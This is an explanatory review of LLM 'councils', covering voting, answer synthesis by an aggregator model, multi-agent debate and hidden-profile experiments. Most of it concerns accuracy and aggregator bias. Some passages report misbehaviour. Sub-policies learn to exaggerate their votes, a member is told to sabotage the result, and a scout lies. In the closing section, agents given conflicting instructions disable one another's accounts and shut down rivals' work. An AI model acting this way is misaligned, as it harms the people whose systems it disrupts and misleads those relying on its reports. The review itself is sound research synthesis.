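If at least three options can win, every voting rule without chance or a dictator sometimes gives a voter this incentive to misreport its ranking, as Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. Letting a randomly drawn member decide removes the incentive, but then a compromise that is no member's first choice can never win. Alamdari and colleagues expect a similar impossibility result to hold for their method.

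Whether sub-policies inside one agent learn to exaggerate depends on how they are trained. A sub-policy that learns to predict its own future reward accurately gains nothing by exaggerating, because an inflated score counts as a prediction error. This is why variance voting was safe from tactical votes. If training instead rewards a sub-policy for the outcomes its votes bring about, it will reinforce exaggeration whenever exaggeration works, even if nobody designed the sub-policy to deceive. The Nash-voting programs, which learned together from the same episodes, show that joint training doesn't prevent this.

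Inferring members' values from their behaviour makes manipulation harder. Alamdari and colleagues point out that a member would have to act against its own preferences in exactly the way that shifts the inferred ranking in its favour. A language model prompted to defend one value can manipulate the result more easily, because it only has to give a more extreme score.

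## Letting one model write the combined answer

Suppose the mayor has decided to evacuate and asks each of her five models for a written plan. A program can't count votes for the plans, because no two are the same. It could split them into instructions and keep those that appear in at least three plans, but instructions from different plans may not fit together. A departure time in one plan may depend on a bus route that only that plan uses. The program would also delete anything found in only one or two plans, however useful.

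The council can instead select one plan or synthesise a new one. Selection leaves the chosen plan unchanged, which keeps it coherent but loses whatever the other four did better. If D's plan has the best bus routes and only E's accounts for a care home without transport, selection loses one of these advantages. In synthesis, an aggregator model writes a new plan that can include both. It can also omit the care home, or combine D's routes with E's departure times so that people arrive after their bus has left.

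### From ranking answers to rewriting them

In *LLM-Blender* (2023), an early system, a program called PairRanker compares the members' answers two at a time, ranks them and passes the top few to a second program, GenFuser, which writes a single answer from them. When ChatGPT ranked the outputs of 12 methods, LLM-Blender's average place was 3.2, compared with 3.9 for the best single model. Part of this gain came from selection, since PairRanker's top choices already did better than any single model.

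A year later, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) left out the ranking and added more rounds of writing. Six models answer a request. Each of the six then reads all six answers and writes a new one, and a final model turns this second set into the output. This takes 13 model calls per request. The instructions are to write a refined answer instead of a copy, and they include a warning that some of the information may be biased or incorrect.

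AlpacaEval 2.0 tests models on 805 requests. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with GPT-4's own answer to the same request, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for answer length. The mixture scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for WizardLM, the best single model in the mixture.

Wang and colleagues also had the aggregator pick one of the six answers instead of writing its own. Picking did significantly worse, which suggests that writing a new answer improves on what the same model can achieve by selection.

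### Diversity against average quality

A mixture gives the aggregator both more texts and more varied ones. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by testing Self-MoA, in which the same aggregator combines six answers from WizardLM alone. Self-MoA scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for a two-layer mixture of the six models.

Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite, with 61.3% for six different models and 56.7% for six answers from one model. Li and colleagues suspect that Wang and colleagues used a weaker model for the six answers. The original results support this, because they show the same 56.7% for Qwen1.5-110B as the only source of answers. With WizardLM in that role, the score was 63.8%, higher than that of the six-model mixture.

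Adding different models makes the answers more varied, but the added models are usually weaker than the best one. To compare the two effects, Li and colleagues used three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. They tried about 70 mixtures on each of three tests and fitted the formula

score = *αq* + *βd* + *γ*

where *q* is the average accuracy of the models that supplied the answers and *d* measures how many distinct answers the six texts effectively amount to. The table shows how many points the score rose when *q* or *d* rose by one standard deviation.

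| Test | Quality (*α*) | Diversity (*β*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Code (CRUX) | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Diversity helped on all three tests, but quality helped more. On the code test, a mixture that lost one standard deviation of quality would have needed to gain about three standard deviations of diversity to keep the same score. All 13 mixtures for which Li and colleagues give detailed scores did worse on code than the code specialist alone, and worse on mathematics than the mathematics specialist alone.

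Mixing models is more likely to help when nobody knows which member suits a question. Li and colleagues pooled the three tests and compared the 13 mixtures with six answers from the best all-round model. Two mixtures beat it, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, but margins this small may be luck because these were the best two of 13.

Another test started by combining 30 answers from one model. Adding a second model of about the same accuracy raised accuracy by around 2%, while adding one that was 5% weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the gaps between the leading models of 2026 may be smaller.

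### A council on 100 research questions

*Council Mode* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested synthesis with much newer models. The September version of the paper, retitled *An Inspectable LLM Council*, uses the 100 questions of DRACO, a benchmark of research tasks in ten areas such as law, finance and shopping. Each question has its own grading criteria (3,934 across all questions), most of which describe something a good answer should contain. The models had to answer from memory, without searching the web.

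1. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered the question.
2. An analyst, Grok 4.6, read the three answers under the labels A, B and C. It wrote notes on their claims, sources, agreements and disagreements, with an outline for the final answer.
3. A writer, also Grok 4.6, received the question and the notes, but not the three answers, and wrote the final text.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues also tested what they call direct fusion, in which Grok combined the three answers in a single call without the notes. Grok then answered each question again without seeing any other model's answer. A DeepSeek model graded every text from 0 to 4 on each criterion without knowing which system had written it.

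| System | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle (best of the three members' answers to each question) | 72.35 |
| Council (analyst and writer) | 70.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.52 |
| Direct fusion | 69.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.65 |
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 |

The council scored higher than GPT on 87 of the 100 questions and higher than Gemini on 86. It led Claude by 0.47 points (95% interval −0.69 to 1.61), and each scored higher than the other on 49 questions. The council therefore did about as well as its best member without anyone having to know which member that was, but it offered no measurable improvement over using Claude alone.

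On 42 questions, the council's answer was better than the best of the three it had combined, so synthesis can produce a better answer than any selector could pick. But it fell short of the best answer on 57 questions, and these losses outweighed the gains, which is why the oracle scored higher.

Grok's results suggest that an aggregator doesn't need to be able to write the best answer itself. Grok's solo answers scored about 20 points lower than the combined answers it wrote. However, the solo score probably understates its ability. Its solo answers averaged 2,277 words, less than half the length of Claude's, and it used its default reasoning setting while the three members used high effort.

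#### Whether the analyst's notes helped

The council scored 1.87 points higher than direct fusion (interval 0.33 to 3.48), but the notes may not be the reason. The company's system gave all the council's answers the model label "grok-4.6-build", but it gave that label to only 68 of direct fusion's answers and labeled the other 32 "grok-4.6". On the 68 questions with matching labels, direct fusion scored 1.69 points higher and won 43 questions to the council's 20.

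So the council won 29 of the 32 questions on which the labels differed, by an average of about 9 points, and its whole advantage came from those questions. The two labels may refer to different models, or something else may have changed between the runs, which took place three days apart. Wu and colleagues looked at this split only after seeing the results, so it doesn't show that the notes do harm. But the study gives no good reason to believe that the notes improve the score.

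Using the notes also required more tokens and time. The analyst and writer together produced 26,471 tokens per question, compared with 8,642 for direct fusion, and took about eight minutes instead of two and a half. With the members' answers included, the council produced 70,413 tokens per question, nearly three times as many as Claude alone.

All these scores depend on model judges. A second judge, a GLM model, graded a sample of 30 questions and agreed with the first judge on 22 of them about whether the council or direct fusion did better. The judges agreed on only 18 when the comparison was with Claude, as one might expect when two systems are about equally good. Neither judge could look anything up, so a confident false statement may have earned credit if it matched the wording of a criterion.

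Wu and colleagues had claimed much more in April. In that version, which used older models and different tests, they reported that 10.7% of the council's claims were false, compared with 16.7% for the best single model. They argued partly that three models with error rates of 16% to 19% would all be wrong together only about 0.5% of the time. This figure assumes independent errors, although the paper acknowledged that shared training data would weaken the effect. They also reported a reduction of at least 85% in "bias variance", but this measures how much performance varies between subjects, so a council could score well on it and still lean to one side on every political question.

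### Points that only one member makes

Because DRACO lists the points that each answer should contain, Wu and colleagues could trace which points the combined answer kept. They counted a point as made if the judge gave it at least 3 out of 4. The last column shows the expected result of picking one of the three answers at random.

| Members that made the point | Number of points | Kept by council | Kept by direct fusion | Kept by a random pick |
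| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% | 66.7% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% | 33.3% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0% |

The council kept more than a random pick would have, but it lost nearly half of the points that only one member made. Such points made up 205 of the 302 it lost. A user might consult several models to get points like these.

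Some caution about such points is reasonable, because when the models answer from memory, a figure that appears in only one answer may be made up, and the aggregator can't check it. In this case, though, the graders wanted every point that was lost.

The grading may also account for some of the loss. If one member barely earned a 3 on a point and the others earned 2, the point counts as that member's alone, and a council answer that earns 2 counts as having lost it. Even when the requirement was a full 4, the council kept only 54.9% of such points.

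The bottom row shows how little synthesis can add without new information. All the members missed the same 933 points, more than a quarter of the total, and the council added only 21 of them. On the six questions that asked for specific facts, the council averaged 44.20, below both GPT and Gemini.

#### A success and a failure

One task was to analyze New Zealand's structural-steel market. GPT's answer included a stadium's opening year and a table of employment by year. Claude's lacked both but suggested ways to estimate steel tonnage, for which there was no official series. The analyst told the writer to present GPT's table as a range of estimates, not official data. The final answer included the stadium's opening year, Claude's methods and the table with that warning. It scored 88.1, compared with 81.7 for GPT, 67.6 for Claude and 58.9 for Gemini.

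On another question, about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, the council scored 57.4, lower than all three of its members, whose scores ranged from 57.5 to 65.8. The saved notes show how it lost some of the points.

- The analyst excluded any ranking that put a particular insurer first, because nobody had compared the wording of the policies. The criterion asked for a ranking, so the council got 1 out of 4, where GPT and Gemini had 3.
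- Gemini and Claude each got 4 for saying whether a budget of €15,000 was enough. The council repeatedly called this uncertain and got 1.
- A list of records to request from insurers passed from the notes into the final text almost unchanged. It earned only 2, because the judge wanted the answer to present them as case studies requested under a confidentiality agreement.

Refusing to rank insurers may well be the more honest answer, and the third loss is largely a matter of phrasing. The loss on the budget is more worrying, because a client needs to know whether the money is likely to be enough, and two members had given a usable answer. An aggregator that treats every difference between its members as a reason for doubt can produce a text more cautious than any of theirs.

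#### Unusual ideas

Having one model write the combined answer may harm ideas more than facts. In *LLM councils show groupthink* (June 2026), Krishnan gave a group of models 16 open-ended tasks, half on strategy and half on writing. He compared a plain blend by another model, a council with peer review like Karpathy's, and a selector that picked one answer. He then had a model split every answer into separate ideas, grouped those with the same meaning, and had two judges rate them without knowing where they came from.

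The blend kept 22% of the good ideas that appeared in only one answer, and the council with peer review kept 24%. One lost idea, from a plan for recovering damaged customer data, was to ask users to confirm doubtful details, such as their address, at their next login. The council kept about a third of the ideas that several models shared, so peer review seems to have favoured consensus.

The selector kept 37% of the ideas found in only one model's answer, but only 24% of the shared ones. The 24% is hard to explain. If there were three answers, as Krishnan's description implies, each shared idea was in at least two of them, so picking an answer at random should keep it at least two-thirds of the time. Either there were very few shared ideas, as Krishnan warns, or the matching missed many ideas that were still there. If the matching missed them, blending would also have lost fewer ideas than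 he reports.

*Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) repeats the finding and connects it with the way human groups overlook what only one member knows. Azhar and Warren worked on the experiment with Krishnan, so their paper does not add a second measurement.

### The aggregator's preferences

An aggregator may favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its content, such as its author, its style or its place in the prompt. Researchers have mostly measured such preferences in models that judge answers. A model that writes the combined answer also has to choose which answers to rely on, so the same preferences probably affect it, though perhaps not to the same degree.

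*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models judge how well other models handled customer complaints. Each judge favoured models from its own family most, with the strongest effect for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and a much smaller one for GPT-5. The judges also favoured or marked down other families. Choosing an aggregator from outside the council, as Wu and colleagues did with Grok, therefore removes the most obvious conflict of interest but does not guarantee neutrality.

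A model that prefers its own answer may be right. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) calls the preference legitimate if a panel of other judges agrees and illegitimate if the panel prefers the other answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also compares models' judgements with reference judgements. Two models trained to reason at length still overrated their own answers relative to the reference, and their bias was not necessarily smaller than that of ordinary models.

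#### Style and repetition

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, used 220 competition math problems to measure the effect of style. They took worked solutions from groups of three small models and had the same models choose among the conflicting answers. A correct answer was available in 83.6% of cases, but a majority vote selected it in only 72.2%. An aggregator that read the reasoning could in principle close this gap.

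They showed each distinct answer once, with one worked solution, then repeated the test after a model rewrote all the solutions in the same plain prose. The rewriting raised accuracy in eight of 12 settings, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three. The changes ranged from −2.8 to +5.7 points and averaged about +1.4. So style seems to mislead these models somewhat, although clearer prose may also have made some solutions easier to follow.

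Repeating an answer had a more striking effect. After a model had chosen an answer, Lee and colleagues showed it the choices again, with its own choice once and the strongest rival twice. The models abandoned 59.8% of their wrong choices and 19.1% of their right ones. Repetition did not cause all of these changes, because models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. The second copy of the rival was also usually a different worked solution, which may have contained a new argument.

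Lee and colleagues use this weakness as a test. A choice that survives when it is in the minority is more likely to be right, so their method gives priority to answers that at least one model sticks to and most models support in the second round. They report higher average accuracy than competing methods, but only for mathematics problems with a single final answer that models can repeat, which a ten-page plan does not have.

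#### Position and length

Lee and colleagues also tried reversing the order of the answers. This identified wrong choices only slightly better than repeating the question, so it provides little evidence about how strongly position affects an aggregator. Wu and colleagues always presented the three members in the same order. If Grok gave more weight to the first text it read, that would look like a preference for a particular model. Shuffling the order for each question would prevent this confusion.

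The length of an answer can greatly affect how a model judges it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, WizardLM won 62.3% of comparisons before the adjustment for length and 51.3% after it. An aggregator with the same bias toward length would rely too heavily on the member that writes the most. Wu and colleagues instructed their judge to ignore length but did not test whether the instruction worked. Their council's answers were about 16% longer than those from direct fusion.

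Karpathy's system removes the models' names before its members rank the answers, but this hides only the most explicit clue. The style, length and order of the texts are still visible, as is the number of members that agree. Lee and colleagues remove another clue by having the answers rewritten in one style, but they instructed the rewriter to keep the original length. Their method also lists the answers from most to least common, so an aggregator could still use position to judge popularity.

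#### How much depends on the choice of aggregator

The choice of aggregator can matter as much as the choice of members. Wang and colleagues gave six different aggregators the answers from the same six models.

| Aggregator | Score on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 61.3% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 59.3% |
| WizardLM | 52.9% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 45.0% |
| dbrx-instruct | 41.5% |

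With the last three, the council did worse than WizardLM alone, which scored 51.3%. WizardLM was the best source of answers but gained little from reading the other models' answers, so the strongest member is not necessarily the best aggregator.

The small models in Lee and colleagues' 2026 study also differed when they chose among the same rewritten answers, with the best and worst of each group of three between 7 and 12.5 points apart. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the researchers left out any choice that a program couldn't read. No similar comparison seems to exist for the leading models of 2026. Wu and colleagues used only Grok as the aggregator, so the council's tie with Claude might have been a win or a loss with a different one.

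### Showing disagreements instead of merging them

A council can also leave its members' answers unchanged and add a summary, as Microsoft's Researcher does in its Council mode. The summary points out what each of the two reports contributes that the other doesn't, and according to Microsoft, the user can then choose one report or combine ideas from both. PluralPrompt, a tool described in CIP's *Collective Intelligence with LLMs*, states the consensus and shows each model's answer beside it.

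This keeps the points that only one member makes, at least for readers who read every report. Many users will probably read only the summary. A model writes the summary too, and it can miss a disagreement or mistake a difference in wording for one. gauravanand's announcement gives benchmark scores for Critique, in which one model reviews another's draft, but none for Council, so the scores don't show whether people make better decisions when they see the disagreement.

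As a compromise, Wu and colleagues don't let their writer mention the members or the synthesis, so the final answer looks like the work of one author, but they keep the analyst's notes available. Readers can use the notes to find out why the insurance answer has no ranking, for example. The notes average 7,150 words, compared with 4,746 for the answer, so they are more useful for investigating a particular doubt than for routine reading. The April version instead put the points of agreement, the disagreements and the findings from single models in separate sections of the answer.

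The better format for the mayor depends on what she has to do next. When she is deciding whether to evacuate, she needs to know about a three-to-two split among the models. Once she orders an evacuation, bus drivers need one plan with one set of departure times, because conflicting timetables would be dangerous. An aggregator could write a single plan and attach a short list of the disagreements it settled and the points it took from only one model. The care home without transport would be on that list, and someone could phone to check it.

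## Letting the members discuss before they decide

An aggregator model can drop a point that only one member makes, and that member gets no chance to object. Deliberation gives the member that chance and lets the other members read the point and revise their answers. If only one of five evacuation plans mentions a care home without transport, the other four members can add a bus to their own plans.

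Most experiments on deliberation use a procedure called multi-agent debate. Despite the name, nobody assigns the members to opposite sides.

1. Each member answers the question without seeing any other answer.
2. The program sends every member the question again, together with its own answer and the others', and asks it to use them as advice in revising its answer.
3. The program repeats the second step for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
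4. A vote on the members' latest answers decides the result.

Discussion could improve on a plain vote by letting members correct one another and pool facts. A model that has made a calculation error can fix it after reading another member's correct calculation. If one member has information that a bridge will flood and another that the tunnel is blocked, discussion can combine the two facts, but a vote can't because it only counts conclusions.

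In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that copies of a model could correct false statements and reason better by reading one another's answers. ReConcile soon applied the idea to a "round table" of different models.

### How much of the gain comes from the vote

A debate that ends in a vote may do well simply because of the vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of the discussion from that of the vote by also taking a vote on the answers given before any discussion. They used five copies of a small model and seven tests, on subjects ranging from arithmetic to medicine. The table gives the average accuracy.

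| Model | One copy alone | Vote on first answers | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting on the first answers did best with both models, and longer discussions did worse than short ones. But with Qwen, the vote's lead came entirely from the two mathematics tests. On the other five, two rounds of discussion scored about one point higher than the vote. This is surprising because mathematical arguments should be the easiest to check, though models this small may be poor at checking them.

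Debate may have succeeded in earlier work partly because a program misread the models' answers. Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they extracted the final answers by the 2023 study's method, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the models to state their answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

Larger models gave similar results. With three copies of GPT-4, the votes before and after discussion scored within about 1.5 points of each other on each of four tests. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

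*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports much the same for models of seven to eight billion parameters. Discussion between identical copies used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each copy correct its own answer alone, and it was no more accurate. The copies started adopting one another's answers after very little contact. They conformed more when their answers were made more random, although randomness might be expected to add variety. The paper limits its conclusion to small, identical models that receive no guidance on how to discuss.

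### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model that works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the city should evacuate, and each of five members has an urn with three balls marked "evacuate" and two marked "stay". A member answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. Every member then adds a matching ball to its urn for each answer it sees, including its own.

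On average, three of the five answers are right. Adding three right balls and two wrong ones gives six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%. In one discussion all five answers may be right, which raises the share to 80%. In another only one may be right, which lowers it to 40%. But if *pₜ* is the share of right balls after round *t*, its expected value after the next round is the same:

E[*pₜ*₊₁] = *pₜ*

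Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

In this example, one round of discussion lowers the accuracy of a five-member majority vote from 68.3% to 66.7%. Each member is as accurate as before on average, but all five have added the same balls, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The argument mainly assumes that the members start with the same beliefs and all see the same answers, and that every answer carries equal weight, whatever reasons come with it. Under the second assumption, a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one.

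The second premise is least plausible when members can check an argument. If each right answer added two balls, because the others could confirm the calculation, the average share of right balls would rise from 60% to about 68% in one round. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate converges to the truth if it has a correct answer to start from. The two proofs reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how members respond to one another.

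Choi and colleagues explored what better persuasion could achieve by using the answer key to stop any copy from abandoning a right answer. On a test of formal logic, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. It can't be done in practice because it requires knowing the answers in advance, but the gain shows how much accuracy the models lost when discussion led them to abandon right answers.

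If the martingale described real discussions well, the members' average accuracy would stay roughly flat from round to round. With Qwen, it rose only from 82.3% to 83.4% over five rounds on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. On formal logic, it dropped from 49.4% to 40.5%, falling in every round. Wrong answers seem to have been more persuasive than right ones, which would explain this decline better than chance.

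These averages also leave out the first exchange, because the paper's round 1 comes after the members have read one another's first answers. On arithmetic, copies averaged 81.4% working alone and 54.0% in round 1. The longer prompt may have confused such a small model, whatever the other answers were. The martingale is therefore more useful as a neutral starting point than as a description of what these models did.

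The first premise fails when the members differ in ability. In the urn model, reading one another's answers then lowers the strong members' belief in the correct answer and raises the weak members' belief in it. The group's average belief doesn't change if all members have the same number of balls and see all the answers. But members with more balls change their minds more slowly, so when the numbers differ, the average moves toward those members' beliefs. It rises if they are right and falls if they are wrong.

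### When one member knows more than the rest

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether a group of models makes good use of its best-informed member. They borrowed three exercises that psychologists use with human groups. In one, a crew has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. The group's error is the number of places between each item's position in its ranking and in NASA's, added up over all 15 items.

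One of the four members, the expert, received the reasons behind NASA's ranking. All four first gave an opinion independently, then discussed the question for four rounds and voted. The members were all Claude 3.5 Haiku, all GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two. Both were small models even in 2024. The table shows the average error, so lower is better.

| Exercise | Expert alone | Group, expert not named | Group, expert named | Group of four experts |
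| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Choosing a student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Groups of four experts did about as well as one expert, so discussion itself did not make the answers worse. Groups fell short of their expert when the other three members knew less. Naming the expert made little difference in the two survival exercises, even though the other members were prompted to adopt the expert's ranking and avoid compromising. Pappu and colleagues cite older studies in which human groups matched their expert once they knew who it was.

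The transcripts suggest why. In one Moon discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits already controlled the temperature. Another member called these points valid but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues had a language model classify such replies across the transcripts. In the Moon exercise, groups that compromised more fell further short of the expert (a correlation of 0.55), while groups that deferred more came closer (−0.44). The pattern was similar in the student president exercise but not statistically significant in the exercise at sea. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not test this by comparing models with and without that training.

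An automatic search for a better prompt reduced the error in the Moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8. The improvement came from instructing the members to copy the expert exactly, which leaves them little reason to discuss. The expert alone still had a lower error, 13.6.

Pappu and colleagues compared groups of two, four and eight, and found that larger groups did worse relative to the expert in all three exercises. They call this expertise dilution. Part of it may be arithmetic, since the single expert is half of a group of two but only an eighth of a group of eight.

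The tendency to compromise may also protect a council against a hostile member. In groups without an expert, Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result, but the group's error barely rose. They suggest that compromise weakens the influence of bad advice as well as good. The final vote would also have limited the damage, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the protection came from the discussion.

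#### What the 41% loss measures

Pappu and colleagues also tested groups of different and mostly stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They report losses of up to 41.1% relative to the expert (37.6% in the paper's first version). In this part of the study, "the expert" is whichever member was right about each question, so the comparison is with the oracle. The conference's lay summary of *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* is clearer, comparing the groups with "simply trusting whichever member was right".

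| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Best member | Discussion, expert named | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

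The 41.1% loss is the relative drop from 47.5% to 28.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On the same test, the group scored only one point below its best member, GPT-5. With discussion, the group came within two points of its best member on four of the five benchmarks but never beat it.

Discussion also beat the plain vote on every benchmark, unlike in the experiments with identical copies. The difference was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 was about twice as accurate as any other member. An equal vote lets three weak members overrule a strong one, whereas in a discussion they can change their minds. (A vote that gave GPT-5 more weight might have achieved the same with much less text.)

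A real council couldn't get the higher scores in that column, because naming an expert for each question required the answer key. The scores are more interesting as a sign of how little the members deferred to the named expert, since they would have matched the oracle if they had copied that expert every time.

### Facts that only one member has

Since the 1980s, psychologists have used an exercise called a hidden profile to study how groups pool information. In it, the facts known to every member favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining what each member knows privately.

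*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives an example in which four members must choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Based on this shared information, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

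One member knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill. No member can work this out alone, and nobody tells the members that their information differs.

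Li and colleagues assembled 65 such tasks, called HiddenBench, and tested groups of copies of 15 models. After discussion, the members chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts. The best groups, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, but a single copy with all the facts reached 98.1%.

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those it could usually solve when given all the facts and seldom otherwise. Low scores before discussion were therefore expected, and the finding is that discussion recovered little of the lost accuracy.

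People also find these tasks hard. On three of them, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. For GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion closed just over half of the gap for people and just under a third for the model.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) repeats the experiment with newer models, all from Anthropic. Groups of four chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property, with 400 episodes for each model. In groups of Mythos 5, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time. For the other models, this happened only 17% to 36% of the time, although one agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four members each tossed a coin, a majority would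 choose the right option 31% of the time, so most of these groups did no better than chance after discussion.

The result for Mythos 5 suggests that better models may largely overcome the problem and that it is not inherent in deliberation. Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models perform better. But among the older models that Li and colleagues tested, neither a model's size nor its accuracy when given all the facts reliably predicted how well a group would do.

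#### The risk of trusting a lone voice

Telling members to take a lone dissenter more seriously is risky because the dissenter could be mistaken or lying. Anthropic also tested this risk by having a model make decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the model could discover this only by noticing that that scout's reports contradicted the others. As the scout lied more often, two Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

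Anthropic says that simply making a model more trusting or more sceptical would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can apparently learn when to believe a claim that only one member makes.

### Changes that make discussion work better

Li and colleagues tried several changes with GPT-4.1 on three hidden-profile tasks.

| Change to the discussion | Accuracy afterwards |
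| --- | --- |
| None | 23.3% |
| An extra member summarises the disclosed facts each round | 10.0% |
| Tell members that they hold different information | 36.7% |
| Tell members to share all their information | 46.7% |
| Have one of the four members dissent | 49.2% |
| Have two of the four members dissent | 34.2% |
| Make every member disclose all its facts before the discussion | 96.7% |

The last change worked so well that the members' main difficulty must have been getting the facts into the discussion rather than reasoning with them. The result even exceeded the 73.3% that a single model achieved with all the facts, which suggests that discussion can help once everyone has the same information, though three tasks are too few to be sure.

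Full disclosure is also easier in an experiment than in practice. Each member in the evacuation example had eight short facts and could list them all. A model advising a real mayor can't list everything it learned in training, and it may fail to identify which of its facts the others lack. A council whose members have read different documents is closer to the experiment, because each member can list the relevant points from its documents before anyone makes a recommendation.

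A single dissenter helped, perhaps because it kept the others from agreeing too early. When all four members were told to be confrontational, they almost never reached a majority for the right option. More rounds of discussion did not reliably help either. Accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, though the margins of error were wide.

Councils often have members answer independently first, so that the first speaker doesn't influence everyone else's starting point. This precaution is not enough by itself, because the members in Pappu and colleagues' experiments answered independently first and still diluted the expert's advice.

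Independent first answers are also less useful if the members think alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) also found that members often converged on similar answers despite attempts to make them more varied.

An organiser who records the members' first answers can compare the vote before discussion with the vote after it. Discussion usually made the vote worse when the members were identical small models and better when they were unequal. The organiser could test both votes on questions with known answers before deciding which to use.

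Choi and colleagues tried to keep members from abandoning right answers, without using an answer key to identify those answers. In one version, a member kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%. That recovered most of the accuracy lost through discussion, but voting without discussion was still slightly more accurate, at 76.9%.

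Pappu and colleagues let members stay silent when they had nothing to add. Accuracy rose from 63% to 71% on MATH-500 but fell from 51% to 48% on SimpleQA. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* instead proposes a leader with supporting members, so that members no longer influence each other equally. Whether this helps should depend on how often the leader is right.

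### Members with incompatible instructions

Sharing facts can't settle a disagreement between members that have been given different goals. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other, and only one could succeed.

All the tested models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflicting instructions and asked a human to step in.

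## Whether a council beats a single model at equal cost

A council of five models makes at least five times as many calls as one model, and more if the members discuss. It is worth the money only if it does better than other uses of the same budget, and many published comparisons don't test this.

### What a fair test needs

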